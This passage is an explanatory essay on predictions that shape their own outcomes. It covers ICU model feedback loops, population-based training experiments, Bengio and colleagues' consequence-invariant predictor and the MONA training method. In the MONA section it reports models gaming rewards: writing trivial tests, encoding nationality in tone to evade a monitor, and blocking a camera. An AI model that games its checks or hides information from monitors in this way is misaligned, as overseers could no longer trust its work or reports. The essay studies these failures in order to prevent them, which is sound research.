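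After retraining, even a calibration check no longer warns that a model's forecasts are influencing outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the next model estimates 0%. That forecast is correct under the hospital's policy, and it would stay correct even if better machines could by then save many of these patients. A hold-out set, in which doctors see no score, could reveal the improvement if those doctors still offered ECMO to some of these patients.

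*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor forecast. These patients are a kind of accidental hold-out set, but not a random one, because their doctors may have seen signs of hope that the model missed.

### Measuring what happens to patients

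Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors. This would show that the cancer centre's policy was harmful regardless of the AUC, because doctors without the model would still treat everyone, and 40% of their patients with fast-growing tumours would survive instead of 20%. A random hold-out set allows the same comparison, so one group of patients can be used both to train the next model and to test whether the current one helps. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that tested a model for emergency admissions by introducing it across primary care in random order.

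Trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date before its trial ends. They also discuss models that forecast a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. With such a model, the cancer centre could have learned that radiotherapy helps only against fast-growing tumours. But building one requires data from randomised trials, or records complete enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

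Official guidance has mostly focused on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the American and European medicines regulators' plans for monitoring AI models centre on predictive performance. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatments prompted by a model might affect its later performance. Many hospitals may not have considered how to retrain models safely, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 review of models already in use, suggests that many have no plan for updates.

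## A predictor trained without seeing the effects of its answers

A hospital with a hold-out set changes which records its next model learns from, but it can keep the same measure of accuracy. Developers of AI forecasters can also keep the same score and change the training. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's system announced that a run was certain because it chose the forecast with the highest expected score, taking into account the forecast's effect on depositors. Many training methods don't search for the highest-scoring forecast in this way. They compare each forecast with what happened afterwards and correct the error, as if the forecast had no effect on the outcome.

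### Learning procedures that reach honest forecasts

The simplest such method is repeated retraining. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks and counts how often a run follows. It then publishes that frequency as its next forecast, because that number would have scored best on those banks. A first forecast of 50% leads to runs 47.6% of the time, so the second forecast is 47.6%. The third is 44.6%, the eleventh is about 12%, and the forecasts settle at 10%, which is honest because runs then follow 10% of the time.

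Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to or near fixed points. Retraining can fail to settle if people react too strongly, as in the clinic whose scores alternated between two values. Smaller corrections make this less likely. Suppose the system adjusts its forecast after every outcome, in the direction that would have raised its quadratic score. With a step size of 0.01, a forecast of 50% rises to 52% after a run and falls to 48% if there is no run. A run follows a 50% forecast 47.6% of the time, so the forecast falls by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and it keeps drifting towards 10%.

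The result depends on how the program calculates the correction. A program could instead try forecasts at random, record the average score of each, and publish the best. It would learn that announcing that a run is certain scores better than an honest forecast of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that some standard reinforcement learning methods work like this, and so bring back the score-maximising forecast.

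No-regret learning is a broader class of methods. Regret is how much more the best rival would have scored than the forecaster did. Oesterheld and colleagues let the rival know the true probability after each publication, but score it on the outcomes that followed the original forecast. If the newspaper always announces a certain run, a rival who said 94.6% would have scored about 0.006 more each time, so the regret keeps growing. A forecaster who always says 10% has no regret on average, even though it scores lower. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecaster could still move back and forth between 10% and 90% instead of settling on one forecast.

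Prediction markets can have a similar effect, because a small trader barely moves the published forecast. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the market forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money. Under the quadratic score, a trader's error on a yes-or-no event is at most

share of the money × influence of the market forecast × distance of the trader's forecast from 50%.

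With 100 equally rich traders and an influence of 0.5, no trader is wrong by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If one trader has half the money, the small traders still forecast accurately, but the market forecast may be wrong. The model assumes that traders affect the event only through the market forecast, so it gives no protection against bettors who push the price of bitcoin directly.

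None of these procedures selects for good fixed points over bad ones. If the newspaper starts retraining from 59%, its forecasts will fall towards 10%. If it starts from 61%, they will rise towards 90%, and most of the banks will suffer runs. The depositors will then be as badly off as if someone had steered them towards a run.

### How selection brings the motive back

As Hubinger warned, a developer can lose this protection without changing how the system is scored, by training many versions side by side and keeping the most successful. If each version of the newspaper's system forecasts for a different group of banks, this selection favours the version that made its banks most predictable.

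Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* using population-based training. This method regularly replaces the worst fifth of the models with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. The model can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier. Models did not learn to do this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training.

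The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which a model plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round and lowers the next round's score by a full point. The researchers trained the models on the present round's score only, so a model that cooperates has learned to give up points now for more later, which they wanted to prevent. Ordinary training almost always produced models that defected. Models trained with population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

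Cooperation could survive even when the researchers compared the models after every round. If one of five cooperating models switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, so the method copies it over another model. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the model it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5 and is replaced by its own copy. This repeats every round, so defection never spreads to the other three models.

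Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward for each move, can bring out the motive even without selection. If a model usually repeats its last move, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and defection mostly follows defection, which makes cooperating look better than it is in the present round. When the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation, the model kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Without such conditions, the models always learned to defect.

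Their third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click on. Showing an article to one type of reader made that type more interested in similar articles, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials with 20 networks each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the site.

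A more accurate recommender might change its readers more even without an incentive to change them, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same accuracy. Population-based training still changed readers more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, but changed them less when it was below. It seems that only the stronger networks could exploit the effect. Ordinary training also changed the readers, because every recommendation in the simulation did.

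The proposed fix was to move each model to a different copy of its environment after every round, so that another model would benefit from any investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, although small populations with the shortest intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the news site, it had no clear effect on how much the readers changed. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site became so different that a network suited to one was poorly suited to the next. The results come from small models in artificial worlds, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection has this effect in commercial systems.

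### A predictor fitted to a fixed dataset

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in July 2026, describes how to train the predictor for Scientist AI, their proposed system without goals. The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning the effects of the predictor's released answers never influence how the developer updates it or chooses between versions. The paper contains definitions, arguments and proofs, but no experiments.

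The developer collects a dataset, then keeps it fixed for a round of training. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with broad assumptions about how the world works and updating them on the data. This target depends only on the starting assumptions and the dataset, so publishing an answer can't change it during that round.

The dataset also separates facts from claims. Only direct measurements, proofs and computational results enter it as facts. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth accelerates upwards, the dataset records that the society made this claim there in 2025, and the predictor must assign a probability to the claim being true. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to explain why people say things instead of imitating them, since a model that imitates people may also pick up their goals.

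They don't yet have a program that converts ordinary text in this way. They also rule out starting from an existing language model for the final system, so a developer would have to train the predictor from the beginning.

### What consequence-invariance means formally

The formal definition uses relabellings of possible futures. Let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of all the ways the world could go that leaves the past alone and doesn't change the probability of anything under the starting assumptions. For example, σ might swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin, along with everything that depends on them. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

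Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x),

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when x is true. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the futures doesn't affect the updates, so that a move from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a move from σQ to σQ′.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has this property. The dataset lies in the past, so σ doesn't change it, and the starting probabilities are the same before and after the relabelling. They also argue that a training objective that rewards outcomes lacks this property. If the objective scores one predictor above another because the first leads to heads and the second to tails, swapping the labels changes the scores.

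In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so no test of accuracy would detect a predictor that steers the number to 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

Consequence-invariance rules out the steering predictor. The situation looks the same if we swap up and down, so the predictor must give an upward move at 3 the same probability as a downward move at −3. The steering predictor breaks this rule because it gives an upward move a 75% probability at both points. But the rule allows a predictor that always pushes the number towards zero, because it treats both sides alike.

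The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has. A bank run and a quiet week are not symmetric, so this condition alone probably wouldn't determine which honest forecast the newspaper publishes. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

### Forecasting the effects of its own answers

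A predictor with no incentive to influence events still has to account for the effects of its forecasts, or it would publish forecasts that its readers' reactions make false. Bengio and colleagues have it answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 90%. It has to treat publication as an action. A well-informed analyst's forecast of 90% would be evidence that the bank was already weak, but deciding to publish that forecast changes only what happens next.

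The predictor learns how forecasts affect events from past data, including cases in which earlier forecasts influenced what happened. The developer could also set up small, harmless cases and add the results to the training data. When training includes a chain of events that starts with one of the predictor's own answers, the updates hold that answer fixed. They can correct the predictor for misjudging how the answer affected depositors, but they can't reward it for affecting them.

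A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q).

For the bank, the scaffold would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and it could select 10% because the predictor forecasts the least harm from publishing it. If no forecast would stay accurate once published, as in the Covid-19 example, the scaffold can publish whichever comes closest. With retraining, the choice of forecast depends on the starting point. The scaffold instead uses a written rule that people can inspect, but someone has to write that rule and decide what counts as harm.

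### The safety bound

A good training target doesn't guarantee a good predictor, because training stops before the predictor matches the target exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

They assume that the designers have specified a harmful event and that the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. For each answer, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it says nothing, and measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If a run has a 20% chance when the newspaper stays silent and a 90% chance when it publishes a forecast of 90%, publishing raises the log-odds by about 3.6. The guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by more than a set amount. A predictor is dangerous if the answers the guardrail lets through, taken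 together, still raise the log-odds of harm by more than the designers allow.

The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. Let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

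If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the overall share of dangerous predictors is an average of the shares in the bands, and none of those can exceed C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder.

For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of all 10,000 mistakes happening would be 1 in 10^20,000. For C, they argue that nothing in consequence-invariant training steers it towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

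The calculation for R is much too optimistic as a guide to real networks, and Bengio and colleagues offer it only to give a sense of scale. A network's mistakes are seldom independent. One false belief, for example that encouraging a user's delusions is harmless, could produce all 10,000 at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption the argument that R is small rests on intuition. Researchers could disprove a claimed value by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The relevant bands are very hard to sample because almost no random network predicts as well as a trained one.

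In a simpler result for the limit, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior as computing power grows and becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses it. This result doesn't require a small C, but both results assume that the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. If the dataset contains too little about a danger, an honest predictor may approve a harmful answer.

Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and datasets designed to produce a harmful predictor. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. This gap is important because two counterfactual oracles could sustain a false bankruptcy forecast that neither could sustain alone.

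### Hidden goals, developers' choices and agents

One objection is that a network might develop a goal of its own even if training never rewards one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still need a coordinated pattern of false answers to do harm, so the bound covers this case. The reply is therefore only as strong as the case that C and R are small.

The predictor's answers might also leave out things it has learned. The design addresses this by having the predictor explain its answers in ordinary-language statements, each with its own probability, and by penalising inconsistent explanations during training. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of a network's knowledge may never appear in such statements, so they regard the problem as only partly solved.

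Developers could also reintroduce the motive by how they choose between versions of the predictor. The proposal lets them compare versions only by performance on the fixed dataset. They can't choose the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, because that would reward it for making events predictable, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Taken literally, the rule also stops them from choosing the version that did the least harm in use. A company that sells forecasts would find the rule hard to follow, because it will want to drop a version that customers dislike and keep one that brings in revenue.

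A later round of training can use a larger dataset that includes the effects of published answers. Bengio and colleagues see no problem with this, because the new predictor is rewarded for explaining those events and the old one gains nothing from causing them. But the old predictor's answers still affect what the new one learns. If the newspaper published a forecast of 90% and runs followed, the next dataset would contain many runs. Repeated rounds could then resemble the retraining described above, unless the predictor correctly attributes the runs to the forecasts.

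Many users will want a system that acts as well as predicts. Bengio and colleagues would put the goals and plans in the scaffold, or use the predictor to check the actions of a separate agent that nobody fully trusts. The whole system may then have goals even though the predictor has none, and their proof does not cover the system's safety. The agent is especially concerning if its developer trains it to get its plans approved, because that training would reward it for finding plans whose dangers the predictor underestimates.

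### Rewarding a step before anyone sees the result

A system that acts can't learn only by explaining a fixed dataset, but its developer can still keep the results of its actions out of its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards of later steps. Under MONA, the credit for a step is

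immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, before the consequences are known, of how useful the step will be. The system can learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense. It gains nothing from a step that secretly makes later rewards easier to earn.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests, even if they were too easy, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, so it received high rewards for programs that failed a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it received lower rewards but wrote better programs.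 Both versions wrote some trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA model's decisions did not get much worse, and it performed about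 as well as possible without knowing nationality.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and eventually scored with both. The MONA agent scored once, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but for a range of planning horizons it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

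### Why the approval must ignore results

In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. Training the model to look only one step ahead did not prevent this, because the approval depended on results and so rewarded summaries that did so.

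This conflicts with the result from the shopping assistant, which gave better advice when shoppers rated it after learning how their purchases had turned out. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and draw the opposite conclusion for very capable systems. Liang and colleagues wanted to stop an assistant from misleading a shopper in a single conversation, and a later rating helps with that. MONA is meant to stop a system from taking several steps to set up a result that only looks good. It doesn't prevent flattery or a false claim that wins approval at once. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers.

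MONA will also almost always earn less reward than ordinary training because it ignores later rewards, and some of what it gives up may be valuable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. An advisor trained with MONA would similarly struggle to learn a good recommendation that nobody could recognise as good until it had worked.

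Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that this trade-off wasn't worthwhile for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring instead. They expected that to change once systems could learn to evade the monitors. They also note that removing a reward for long-term tricks doesn't guarantee that a model won't use them, since it may have learned them elsewhere in training.

The quality of the approval limits how much a system can learn, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could spend heavily on it, for example by running prediction markets or whole research projects to judge a step. A predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues propose could also provide the approval, since the predictor learns nothing from how the step turns out. But training would still reward the system for choosing steps that the predictor overrates.
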